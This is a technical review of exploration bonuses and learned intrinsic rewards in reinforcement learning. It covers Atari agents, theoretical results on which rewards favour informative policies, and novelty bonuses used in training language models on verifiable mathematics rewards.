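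Learning progress and information gain both take more computation than a raw prediction error. To measure learning progress, the system must work out how much each new observation improves the model. Burda and colleagues say that such methods tend to need a lot of computation and are hard to scale, whereas RND needs only one pass through a network for each batch of observations. To compute information gain, the system needs a probability distribution over possible worlds, which for a neural network means a distribution over its weights, and VIME has to approximate that distribution.

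Raw prediction error therefore remains in use, for example in the surprise term that Yamani and colleagues proposed in 2026.

### Bonuses that fade before the agent has finished

A bonus can also disappear too early. For example, a robot starts between two long corridors and has visited each of the first five cells on the left a hundred times, so a count bonus now gives only 0.1 per visit there. Then it happens to enter the right corridor, where every cell gives 1, and training shifts its policy to the right. That corridor turns out to be a dead end. The sixth cell on the left would still give a bonus of 1, but the robot would have to cross the five familiar cells first, and its policy no longer goes that way.

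*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *detachment* for when an algorithm loses track of places worth exploring further, and *derailment* for when the agent's own exploratory behaviour stops it from getting back to such a place. If the way back takes 50 exact steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making a wrong random move at each step, it arrives on about 8% of attempts.

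The episodic memory in *Never Give Up* reduces detachment by making familiar states count as new in each episode. Ecoffet and colleagues' own solution is *Go-Explore*, which keeps an archive of states. It shrinks each game frame so that similar-looking frames fall into the same group, and stores one state per group with the actions that led there. It picks a state from the archive, favouring promising ones, and returns there without exploring on the way, for instance by loading a saved simulator state. It then takes random actions, adds any new groups to the archive, and replaces a stored route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

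Each route is a fixed list of actions, so a single sticky action could ruin it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained policies to imitate the routes, then tested the policies with sticky actions on eleven Atari games that were either hard to explore or had defeated earlier algorithms. The policies beat the average human in all eleven. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under the same conditions. In *Pitfall!*, where no earlier method had scored under those conditions, they averaged 6,954.

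The scores depend on how the algorithm groups states. When it grouped them by the character's room and position, plus the level and keys in *Montezuma's Revenge*, its average score in that game rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. In *Pitfall!*, the average rose to 102,571, close to the maximum of 112,000.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore more directly with a novelty bonus on a simulated robot task. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified shelf, and got a reward only for success. There were four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The novelty bonus was count-based and used the same grouping of states as Go-Explore. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration, the agent with the bonus had found no rewards. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the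 researchers attribute to derailment. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

Loading a saved state is a large advantage, however, and a physical robot can't do it. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version that trains a policy to return to the chosen state. *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses part of the idea by adding a fixed number of exploratory steps at the end of each episode.

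### Bonuses that compete with the task

Without the guarantee of potential-based shaping, a novelty bonus can make a worse policy look better. It might still be worth using if it helped a lot in hard games and did little harm in easy ones. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether bonuses meet both conditions in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*.

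Earlier comparisons of novelty bonuses had also varied the learning algorithm and the amount of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested every bonus with the same agent, Rainbow, which is an improved form of DQN. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was usual, and then ran it on 60 Atari games. Their baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability that, in this study, fell to 1%. They also included *noisy networks*, which explore by adding random noise to the network's weights.

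On *Montezuma's Revenge* the bonuses helped a great deal. After 200 million frames, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. RND, the newer method, was no better than pseudo-counts. On the six other games with sparse rewards, the researchers saw no visible advantage over ε-greedy, which was clearly better in *Gravitar*. The scores after 50 million frames show how uneven the effects were:

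| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,435 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Up 'n Down | 15,097 | 9,151 | 13,116 | 14,622 | 39,546 |

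Rainbow scored 1,460 on *Venture* with only occasional random actions for exploration, using about a fortieth of the frames in Burda and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, PPO scored nothing on the game without RND's bonus, which made the bonus look essential. Across all 60 games, each bonus raised the score in a few and lowered it by a similar amount in others. Only noisy networks gave a clear overall improvement.

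Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. The first was that tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* had made the bonuses too strong for other games, so they retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games. The best weight for the pseudo-count bonus fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, but neither method did better on easy games outside the new tuning set. The second was that agents needed more experience to benefit from the bonuses, so they extended training to a billion frames. Scores in most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* only RND kept improving.

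They suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and trains more often on the parts it predicted badly, so it can learn from a rare event without a bonus to make the agent repeat it. The comparison leaves out some components used with the original bonuses, such as RND's separate value estimates. It shows that the bonuses alone add little to a strong agent, but a complete system built around one may do better. Agent57, for example, learns how much weight to give its bonus during training, and other methods learn the bonus itself so that it can stop once the agent has found the goal.

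### An alarm and a random display

Better engineering might fix a badly weighted bonus or a weak learning algorithm. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask what would happen if an agent maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent makes a choice that it can't reverse:

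- If it *inspects*, it finds out whether the alarm will ever ring, but not when. The display then stays off.
- If it *plays*, it doesn't find out, but the display stays on. From then on, the agent's choice of button sets the digit on the display and a coin flip sets the colour.

In both cases, every other observation after the start shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment. The display follows the same known rule whatever the alarm does, so watching it gives no information about the alarm.

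Viteri and colleagues judge which choice explores better by comparing the two policies' *histories*, the complete records of their actions and observations. One policy explores at least as well as another if a program can turn its history into an imitation of the other's. The program may use random numbers and wait for a longer history, but it has no other information about which world it is in. In every possible world, the imitations must match the probabilities of the other policy's histories to any required accuracy.

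A program can imitate the player from the inspector's history by copying the alarm observations, pressing buttons by the player's rule and flipping coins for the colours. No program can imitate the inspector from the player's history. Suppose the player has made 1,000 alarm observations without hearing a ring. Its history looks the same whether the alarm will ring on the next one or never, so the program can only guess what an inspection would have reported. If it guesses "will ring" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q when the alarm will ring and q when it never will, so its worst-case error is at least 1/2. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later still. In general, a policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2.

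Inspecting is therefore strictly better by this criterion. But three common kinds of intrinsic reward are highest for playing.

With a count-based bonus, each observation has one of four labels, and the agent earns 1/√n for the nth occurrence of a label. After an inspection, almost every observation is "display off" or "no alarm", which share the label 0, so an agent that inspects earns at most about 20 over 100 steps. An agent that keeps pressing the same button gets observations spread over three labels and earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection.

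**Surprise.** The reward for an observation is −log₂ of the probability that a forecaster gave it, so an unexpected observation earns more. The first observation earns the player and the inspector two bits each on average, although for the player both bits are noise. After that, the player earns more because it has learned less. The display gives the player one bit of surprise every time and gives the inspector none. The alarm is also more rewarding for the player. If it has a 50% chance of never ringing and a 25% chance of ringing at the first opportunity, the player expects 0.81 bits of surprise from the first alarm observation and the inspector expects 0.5.

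The empowerment reward measures how much the agent's actions influence a later observation. If the agent can choose between two digits on a working display, the reward is one bit. When the display is off, the agent can't influence anything, so the reward is zero.

Control of the display arguably has value too. The criterion doesn't count this value because it compares only evidence, and a simulated display provides evidence as well as a real one does. An agent whose task was to operate the display would be right to keep it on.

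### When information gain selects the better policy

Information gain doesn't reward seeing the colours, because a coin flip from a known rule changes no belief about the alarm. With the probabilities above, the total uncertainty about the alarm is two bits. The inspector gets one bit immediately and the other gradually as it watches, while the player gets both gradually. With γ = 0.9, the inspector's discounted reward is 1.68 bits and the player's is 1.27. Viteri and colleagues prove that inspecting has the higher return for every discount factor between 0 and 1 and for every finite number of steps.

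The advantage disappears if the agent adds up rewards forever without discounting, because both policies then earn exactly two bits. As the silence continues, the player becomes almost certain that the alarm will never ring, so its *average* uncertainty shrinks to zero. But at any given time, the alarm still rings later in some possible worlds, and the imitation error in the worst of them is still 1/2.

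Undiscounted information gain does reward every strict improvement if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a positive starting probability. For example, if every world has a starting probability of at least 1%, an imitation with an average error of ε can't have an error above 100ε in any one world, so a small average error guarantees a small worst-case error. With infinitely many worlds, Viteri and colleagues need further conditions, including that no sequence of worlds approaches a limit outside the set. The alarm example breaks this condition because, as the delay grows, the worlds approach one in which inspecting the machine indicates that an alarm will sound, but it never does. That world isn't in the set.

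How the bonus measures a change of belief also matters. In another example, four unknown bits describe sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals three one at a time and never reveals the last. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, because the second action's three smaller changes add up to more than the first action's single large one.

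Rewarding learning progress has a related weakness. One version, *compression progress*, rewards the agent when its model finds a shorter description of everything it has seen so far. Viteri and colleagues give the example of a machine with two buttons, one that reveals an unknown bit about the world and one that returns a random bit. Whichever button the agent presses, the machine repeats the resulting bit for ever. Both buttons therefore produce the same kind of data for a compressor that has no information about which is which. Viteri and colleagues show that, for any such compressor, a reward-maximising policy can press the useless button under one of the two possible wirings. It remains open what happens if the compressor has a description of the possible worlds.

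Viteri and colleagues also construct a score, based directly on imitation errors, that rewards every strict improvement for any set of possible worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. They tested simplified versions by exact planning on 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds each. In 18 of these problems, the version that minimised the average error gave a smaller worst-case error on longer, unseen interactions than a reward for squared changes of belief. They chose this test after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins, so they don't claim their score is better in general.

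The paper's results concern the policies that maximise each reward, not what a learner sees during training. An agent that learns by trial and error may inspect in some episodes and play in others, so its training data can contain the inspection's answer even if its final policy never inspects. The alarm example therefore doesn't predict how well a count bonus will work in practice. But we can't rely on a more powerful learning algorithm to correct these rewards, because a perfect one would leave the display on.

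## Do novelty bonuses help when language models are trained?

A language model trained on verifiable rewards explores only by sampling, and GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers that the model samples. Training therefore strengthens solutions the model already finds sometimes, while solutions it almost never writes may become even rarer.

The side effect is visible in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a model solves question A on half its attempts and question B on 2% of them. Training raises its success rate on A to 95% and lowers its rate on B to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%. But average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the untrained model almost always solves both questions within 256 attempts, while the trained model usually fails to solve B.

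### Does training on verifiable rewards narrow a model?

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models' answers lost variety even on the training questions. They counted the mathematics questions that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, solved at least once during GRPO training, and compared this with the count from an equal number of answers by the untrained models. At first the models in training had solved more questions than the untrained ones, but by the end they had solved fewer. The models in training also gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had not yet solved. Those questions gave no reward signal of their own, so Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spread from the solved questions.

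*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off on test questions. GRPO raised the pass@k of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at small k and lowered it at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets such a pattern as a sign that training mainly shifts probability among solutions the base model already had.

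*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training creates abilities by improving small steps the model can already solve. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem on 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it solves the problem on 60% of attempts. The model now solves problems it would rarely have solved before, though whether to call this a new ability or an improved old one is partly a question of wording.

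The measurements conflict less than the interpretations do. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) report that trained models outperformed their base models at every k up to 64. Tuyls and colleagues measured up to k = 256, where a loss of rare solutions is easier to see. However, some of the successes that a base model gains only at very large k may be lucky guesses, because the checker tests only the final answer.

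### What counts as a new answer

Almost every long answer is new as a string of words, so counting exact repeats is useless, as it was for Atari frames. Song and colleagues count final answers instead. Their untrained models gave fewer than 50 different ones per question on average, even with many samples. If answer a to question x has appeared N(x, a) times, the bonus is proportional to

min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

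They apply the update only to the reasoning, not to the final answer. Otherwise, the model could earn the bonus by ending familiar reasoning with an unusual number.

This bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test scores. Its square root comes from uncertainty about an average reward, which is absent here because one check settles whether an answer is right. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus harmed generalisation by encouraging the model to return to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixes this. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. This version gave the best pass@k in most of their settings.

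With a bonus based on historical counts, a model can earn the reward by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group, which doesn't improve pass@8. Song and colleagues therefore also tried penalising repetition within the group. On unsolved questions, this raised the number of distinct answers in a group of eight from 4.8 under GRPO to 5.4, and it preserved more variety at the end of training. Giving a bonus for unique answers sounds similar but brought no meaningful improvement.

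Two solutions can reach the same number by different methods, and a tally of final answers can't tell them apart. Tuyls and colleagues look at the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to predicting each token. They average these over an answer and compress the result to a list h of 512 numbers. For a group of k answers, the bonus for answer i is

β hᵢᵀ M⁻¹ hᵢ,  where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₖhₖᵀ

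The matrix M records how strongly the group's answers point in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible. Statisticians call hᵀM⁻¹h a *leverage score*. For example, if λ = 1 and a group has seven answers with h = (1, 0) and one with h = (0, 1), then M has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each of the seven common answers scores 1/8, and the odd one scores 1/2. When answers fall into separate types like this, the score is 1/(λ + n), where n is the number of answers of that type. The score therefore works like a count bonus, but it can also be used when answers never repeat exactly.

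With this bonus, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct no longer scored below its base model at large k, but its scores at low k fell slightly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, 80 answers from the new model were as likely to include a correct one as 256 from the GRPO model. The new model's solutions were also less probable under the base model, which suggests that it did more than repeat the base model's most likely solutions.

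The two methods below use other measures of novelty. One is how far an answer's *embedding* is from those of earlier answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The other is RND error, the gap between the output of a trained network and that of the fixed random network it learns to match. A higher error means a more novel answer.

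### A separate model to explore

Punjwani and Goldblum argue that novelty bonuses cause trouble when they are given to the model that will be deployed. A mathematics reward covers only a narrow part of what a language model has learned. If the bonus damages the rest, the reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't correct the damage. Their method, *Exploration-Distillation* (ExpDis), gives the bonus only to an *explorer*, a copy of the model that won't be deployed.

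1. The explorer trains on mathematics problems with a novelty bonus.
2. A filter selects some of its correct solutions.
3. A separate *student*, starting from the same base model, learns to imitate those solutions.
4. The student then trains on correctness alone.

The explorer's reward for a solution is

r = r_correct + λ · r_novelty · 1[correct] + r_overlong

Here r_correct and 1[correct] are both 1 for a correct solution; for a wrong one they are −1 and 0. The novelty term is an RND error computed on hidden states from three layers of the model, and r_overlong is a penalty between −1 and 0 for solutions near the length limit. With λ = 0.5, a correct solution gets a reward of 1.4 if its novelty is 0.8 and 1.05 if its novelty is 0.1. A wrong solution gets at most −1, regardless of its novelty. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to every solution, training became unstable because the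 model could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

Because the ExpDis bonus rewards only correct solutions, it serves a different purpose from the bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which led the agent towards a reward it had not yet found. The ExpDis bonus is zero on any problem where every attempt fails, so it can't directly guide the explorer to a first success. It helps the explorer keep several ways of succeeding, which may carry over to problems it hasn't solved.

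The filter drops solutions that are wrong, run past a length limit or get stuck in a loop. It then keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 per round, so that easy problems don't dominate. In the full version, several explorers work in parallel, and each round's student becomes the starting point for the next round.

The main comparison is with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and skips groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect. DAPO had 300 training steps, while ExpDis split 300 steps between explorers and students and also had the short imitation stage. The table shows average percentages over five mathematics tests, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@64 after it.

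| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
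| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

The full version's reported scores are 4 to 6 points above DAPO's at pass@1 and 6 to 12 points above at pass@64, but two other rows of the results are suspiciously regular. For all three models and all seven values of k, the longer DAPO run scores within 0.01 of the midpoint between ordinary DAPO and one round of ExpDis. For Qwen3-1.7B at k = 64, the midpoint of 74.64 and 77.83 is 76.235, and the reported score is 76.24. The scores for DAPO with the bonus are just as close to a point three quarters of the way from the base model's score to DAPO's. Separately trained models would not line up like this by chance. Whether these rows are estimates or mistakes, they can't support the claim that ExpDis beats a much longer DAPO run, or that a direct bonus hurts performance in mathematics. They are also a reason to wait for a replication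 before relying on the other rows. Punjwani and Goldblum have released their code and checkpoints, which should make replication easier.

They also tested whether training hurt the model's general knowledge, logic puzzle solving and instruction following. With the bonus added directly to DAPO, the model scored lower on these tests than its base model, while ExpDis avoided this drop. They call the drops modest and only speculate that larger training runs would cause bigger ones.

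The filter and the final training stage, the student's reinforcement learning, both seem necessary. On AIME 2024, one round of ExpDis brought Qwen3-1.7B to 52.8%, against 50.1% for DAPO, but leaving out either step gave about 49.8%. The choice of novelty measure mattered less, since replacing RND with a version of Tuyls and colleagues' bonus lowered the score by about one point on average. None of these tests separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of distilling good solutions into a fresh model. The natural control would be an explorer with λ = 0.

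Beyond some point, more novelty also stopped helping. At λ = 2, the explorer produced almost 24 different final answers per AIME problem, but its student produced fewer than eight, below the base model's nine.

### Adding the bonus to the model itself

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, but it trains a single model. The novelty of a correct answer is 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any stored answer to the same question or any other answer in the group. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. *ExTra* multiplies this novelty by a weight γ and adds the result to the answer's advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards.

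Whether the bonus is added before or after normalisation matters most when all the answers are correct, so their ordinary advantages are zero. If the bonus were added before, the standard deviation would depend only on the novelty scores, and dividing by it would magnify even trivial differences between them. Adding the bonus after normalisation avoids this.

When every answer to a question is wrong, ExTra also cuts the failed solutions into partial ones, picks one that the model wrote with little uncertainty about each next token, and has the model continue from there in a later batch. Low uncertainty predicts later success only weakly. Across 600 partial solutions to 22 problems, the rank correlation between uncertainty and later success was −0.23 within a problem.

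On Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over six mathematics tests, the results were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Restarting from partial solutions only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both (ExTra) | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the gain at pass@1 therefore comes from the bonus. This is better evidence for a novelty bonus than the ExpDis results, because two of the rows differ only in the bonus. It also shows that adding a bonus directly to the trained model does not necessarily hurt its mathematics. Hu and colleagues report only mathematics scores, so any harm to other abilities would not appear.

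The bonus needs careful tuning. Raising γ from 1 to 5 cut pass@1 to 41.6 and pass@16 to 60.9, both below plain GRPO. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, ExTra's advantage over GRPO was only 1.0 point at pass@1 and 2.6 at pass@16. The full method also added about 328 seconds to each training step, and the comparison with GRPO matched the number of steps, not the training time.

The two papers' scores can't be compared directly. With the novelty bonus alone, Hu and colleagues' Qwen3-1.7B scores 31.7% on AIME 2024 at pass@1, whereas Punjwani and Goldblum report 47.8% for the same model after ordinary GRPO. One likely reason for the gap is that Hu and colleagues limited training answers to 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the other paper's limit.

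### Rewarding the group instead of novelty

A developer who wants a higher pass@k can also train on it directly. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) give each answer credit for how much it improves on the best of K − 1 others. With K = 4 and a group of eight, a lone correct answer gets full credit, because any three others are wrong. If four of the eight are correct, each gets 4/35 credit, the chance that three others drawn at random all fail. The method then subtracts a baseline so that the group's advantages add up to zero. Training concentrates on rarely solved questions, and the developer doesn't have to define novelty or weigh it against correctness.

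Takashiro and colleagues report that this method beat GRPO and a bonus for varied token choices on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, again on mathematics. It improved average pass@256 by 2.4% on the smaller model and 5.2% on the larger, compared with an earlier method for the same objective.

### Larger models and other tasks

All these training experiments used mathematics and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Tuyls and colleagues also tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and tasks beyond mathematics, but without any training. They sampled many answers from a fixed model and used the leverage score to choose a small, varied set to check. The strongest models almost always benefited, while the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states distinguish answers poorly. These results are encouraging for larger models, but training can damage a model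 in ways that choosing among its finished answers can't.

The biggest gain came in protein design. The method needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein among 2,048 generated sequences, compared with 240 for random picking. "Plausible" meant that a structure-prediction program gave the protein a high confidence score, not that it had been tested in a laboratory.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, apply a novelty bonus during sampling. While the language model writes several answers in parallel, a small network learns to predict the model's late hidden states from its early ones. Where the prediction is wrong, the method raises the probability of tokens that lead away from that prediction. They report gains in mathematics, science and programming, and more varied creative writing that stays coherent. The language model's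 weights never change, so the bonus can't erode its other abilities.

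## How can a reward be learned from an agent's own experience?

The bonuses described so far all follow a formula that a designer chose in advance, and the same formula can help in one game and hurt in another. The designer can instead give the reward adjustable parameters and have an outer loop tune them so that agents trained on the reward earn more extrinsic reward.

### The best reward for a limited learner

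Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what the outer loop is looking for. Take a particular learner, a distribution of environments it might face, and a function F that scores a whole lifetime of its behaviour. If h is the history that results when the learner trains on reward r in one of those environments, the *optimal reward* is

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

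They were modelling evolution, so they called F "fitness". Later work usually sets F to the extrinsic return.

A reward other than F can work better for a real learner, which spends much of its lifetime searching for a good policy, because a different reward can shorten the search. F itself would be the best reward for a learner that found the best policy immediately. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

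Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated animal on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal's fitness increases by 1 on each step when it is not hungry. Eating stops hunger for only one step, and a thirsty animal can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Drinking doesn't raise fitness directly, but the animal can't keep eating without it.

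The animal learned by Q-learning over 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a fixed number for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based on fitness alone would have equal numbers within each row. Many rewards beat the best one of that kind, and all of them penalised thirst in a hungry animal. In principle, Q-learning can learn from the food reward alone that drinking helps, but it must trace the benefit back through the long walk from water to food. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately. It worked best when the two "hungry" entries differed by 0.04. When they differed by much more, the animal drank so often that it ate too little.

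The most obvious reward, a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the agent explored too little with this reward. The agent's initial estimates are close to zero, so a small negative reward encourages it to try new actions by making those it has already tried look worse, whereas a reward of zero does not.

In a second experiment, the animal had to open boxes to get food, but there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalised a hungry animal less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Animals trained on it practised opening boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready when the food appeared. An observer might call this play or curiosity. The search found this reward only because it scored whole lifetimes, including the later steps when the practice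 helped the animals get food.

### Following the gradient back to the reward

Trying every reward works when the reward consists of a few numbers, but not when it is a neural network. Sorg and colleagues developed a gradient method for agents that plan by looking ahead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived one for agents that learn, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. Their algorithm, LIRPG, trains a policy with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η. The reward network outputs an intrinsic reward r_η(s, a). LIRPG alternates between two steps.

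The policy step is an ordinary policy-gradient update, except that the return includes the learned reward with weight λ:

θ′ = θ + α G_ex+in ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

G_ex+in = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ (r_ex,ᵢ + λ r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ)), summed from time t onwards

The reward step asks how the *extrinsic* return J_ex of the new policy would have changed if η had been slightly different. The reward affects J_ex only through the policy, so the chain rule gives

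∇η J_ex = ∇θ′ J_ex · ∇η θ′

The factor ∇θ′ J_ex is the usual policy gradient for the task, evaluated at the new policy. The other factor comes from differentiating the policy step. The old θ and the extrinsic rewards don't depend on η here, so they drop out and leave

∇η θ′ = α λ Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ ∇η r_η(sᵢ, aᵢ) ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

The algorithm then sets η ← η + β ∇η J_ex, where β is another step size. Estimating ∇θ′ J_ex directly requires a new episode with the new policy. To avoid collecting one, LIRPG reuses the old episode and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it than the old policy was.

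A slot machine with two arms gives an example that can be worked through by hand. Arm A gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and arm B gives 0. The agent pulls A with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the learned reward is η for A and 0 for B. Both θ and η start at 0, so the agent at first pulls each arm half the time. To keep the numbers simple, the agent trains only on the learned reward, with a step size of 1 and exact averages instead of samples.

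1. The expected learned reward is η · sigmoid(θ). The slope of the sigmoid at 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the policy step gives θ′ = 0.25η. Since η is 0, the policy doesn't move, but ∇η θ′ is 0.25.
2. The expected extrinsic reward of the new policy is sigmoid(θ′), whose slope is also 0.25.
3. The product is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is the gradient for η.

With β = 1, η rises to 0.0625. The next policy step moves θ to about 0.016, so the agent pulls A slightly more than half the time. LIRPG instead uses the sum of both rewards in the policy step. With λ = 1, this makes θ′ 0.25, where the sigmoid is a little flatter, and the gradient is about 0.0615.

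On this machine, the learned reward adds no information beyond the payouts themselves. It is more useful when the payout comes late. If an action leads to a reward twenty steps later, the same calculation raises r_η for the action itself, so the agent then gets feedback as soon as it acts.

### Does it help?

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a close relative of A3C, on 15 Atari games. It improved the score in every game, by more than 10% of the human benchmark in nine. In all but two games, it also beat a constant bonus for staying alive. However, LIRPG had an advantage in these comparisons because it was tuned more. For each game, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two settings and reported the best, while plain A2C kept its default settings and the constant bonus was tuned on only two games. They also chose games in which A2C already did well, so the results provide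 little evidence about sparse rewards.

The test on simulated robots was stricter, because LIRPG used the same settings for every task. The researchers made the tasks harder by delivering the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four of the five robots but did worse on the four-legged *Ant*. The learned reward also contained enough information about the task to train a policy without the extrinsic reward. A policy trained this way matched one trained on both rewards in three tasks, did better in one and worse in another.

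### Rewards for a whole lifetime

LIRPG adjusts the reward to raise the return of the current episode, but some behaviour raises the return only in later episodes. Suppose a room contains object A, worth a random amount between −1 and 1, and object C, worth a random amount between 0 and 0.5, and both values stay fixed across episodes. In a single episode, C is the better choice because it averages 0.25 and A averages 0. But an agent that tries each once and then keeps choosing the better one averages about 0.40 per episode from then on. Over 50 episodes, ignoring discounting, it collects about 19, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

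Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, therefore train the reward on the *lifetime return*, the discounted extrinsic reward over all of an agent's episodes:

G_life = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ₊₁, summed over the T steps of the lifetime

J(η) = the average of G_life over random starting policies and random tasks

Each lifetime begins with an untrained policy and a newly drawn task, and only the reward function carries over from earlier lifetimes. The policy trains only on this learned reward.

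The reward function is a recurrent network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. It takes in the agent's entire history, including states, actions, extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes, and outputs one number. An ordinary policy in these experiments can carry information from one episode to the next only through its slowly changing weights. The reward network's memory carries over between episodes, so it can reward the agent for visiting A in one episode and C in the next.

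The researchers tried this in four small grid worlds.

In the Empty Rooms task, an invisible goal lies somewhere in four rooms and stays there for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to go to places they had not visited, much as a count bonus does. Once an agent found the goal, the reward led it straight back there in every later episode, because each training task had contained exactly one goal. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with a count bonus, which, like ICM's bonus, kept rewarding exploration after the goal had been found.

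**Random ABC** is the room with objects A and C, plus an object B that is never worth more than 0. In one example, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The learned reward led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second, and then back to A, and it penalised B throughout. Average performance was close to that of a strategy the researchers wrote by hand, knowing the ranges of the objects' values.

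In **Key-Box**, the objects are now locked in boxes, and the agent must first pick up a key that gives no reward. Everything moves between episodes, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, but with the learned reward they came close to the best possible exploration. A key opens the boxes in every lifetime, so the outer loop could build this fact into the reward.

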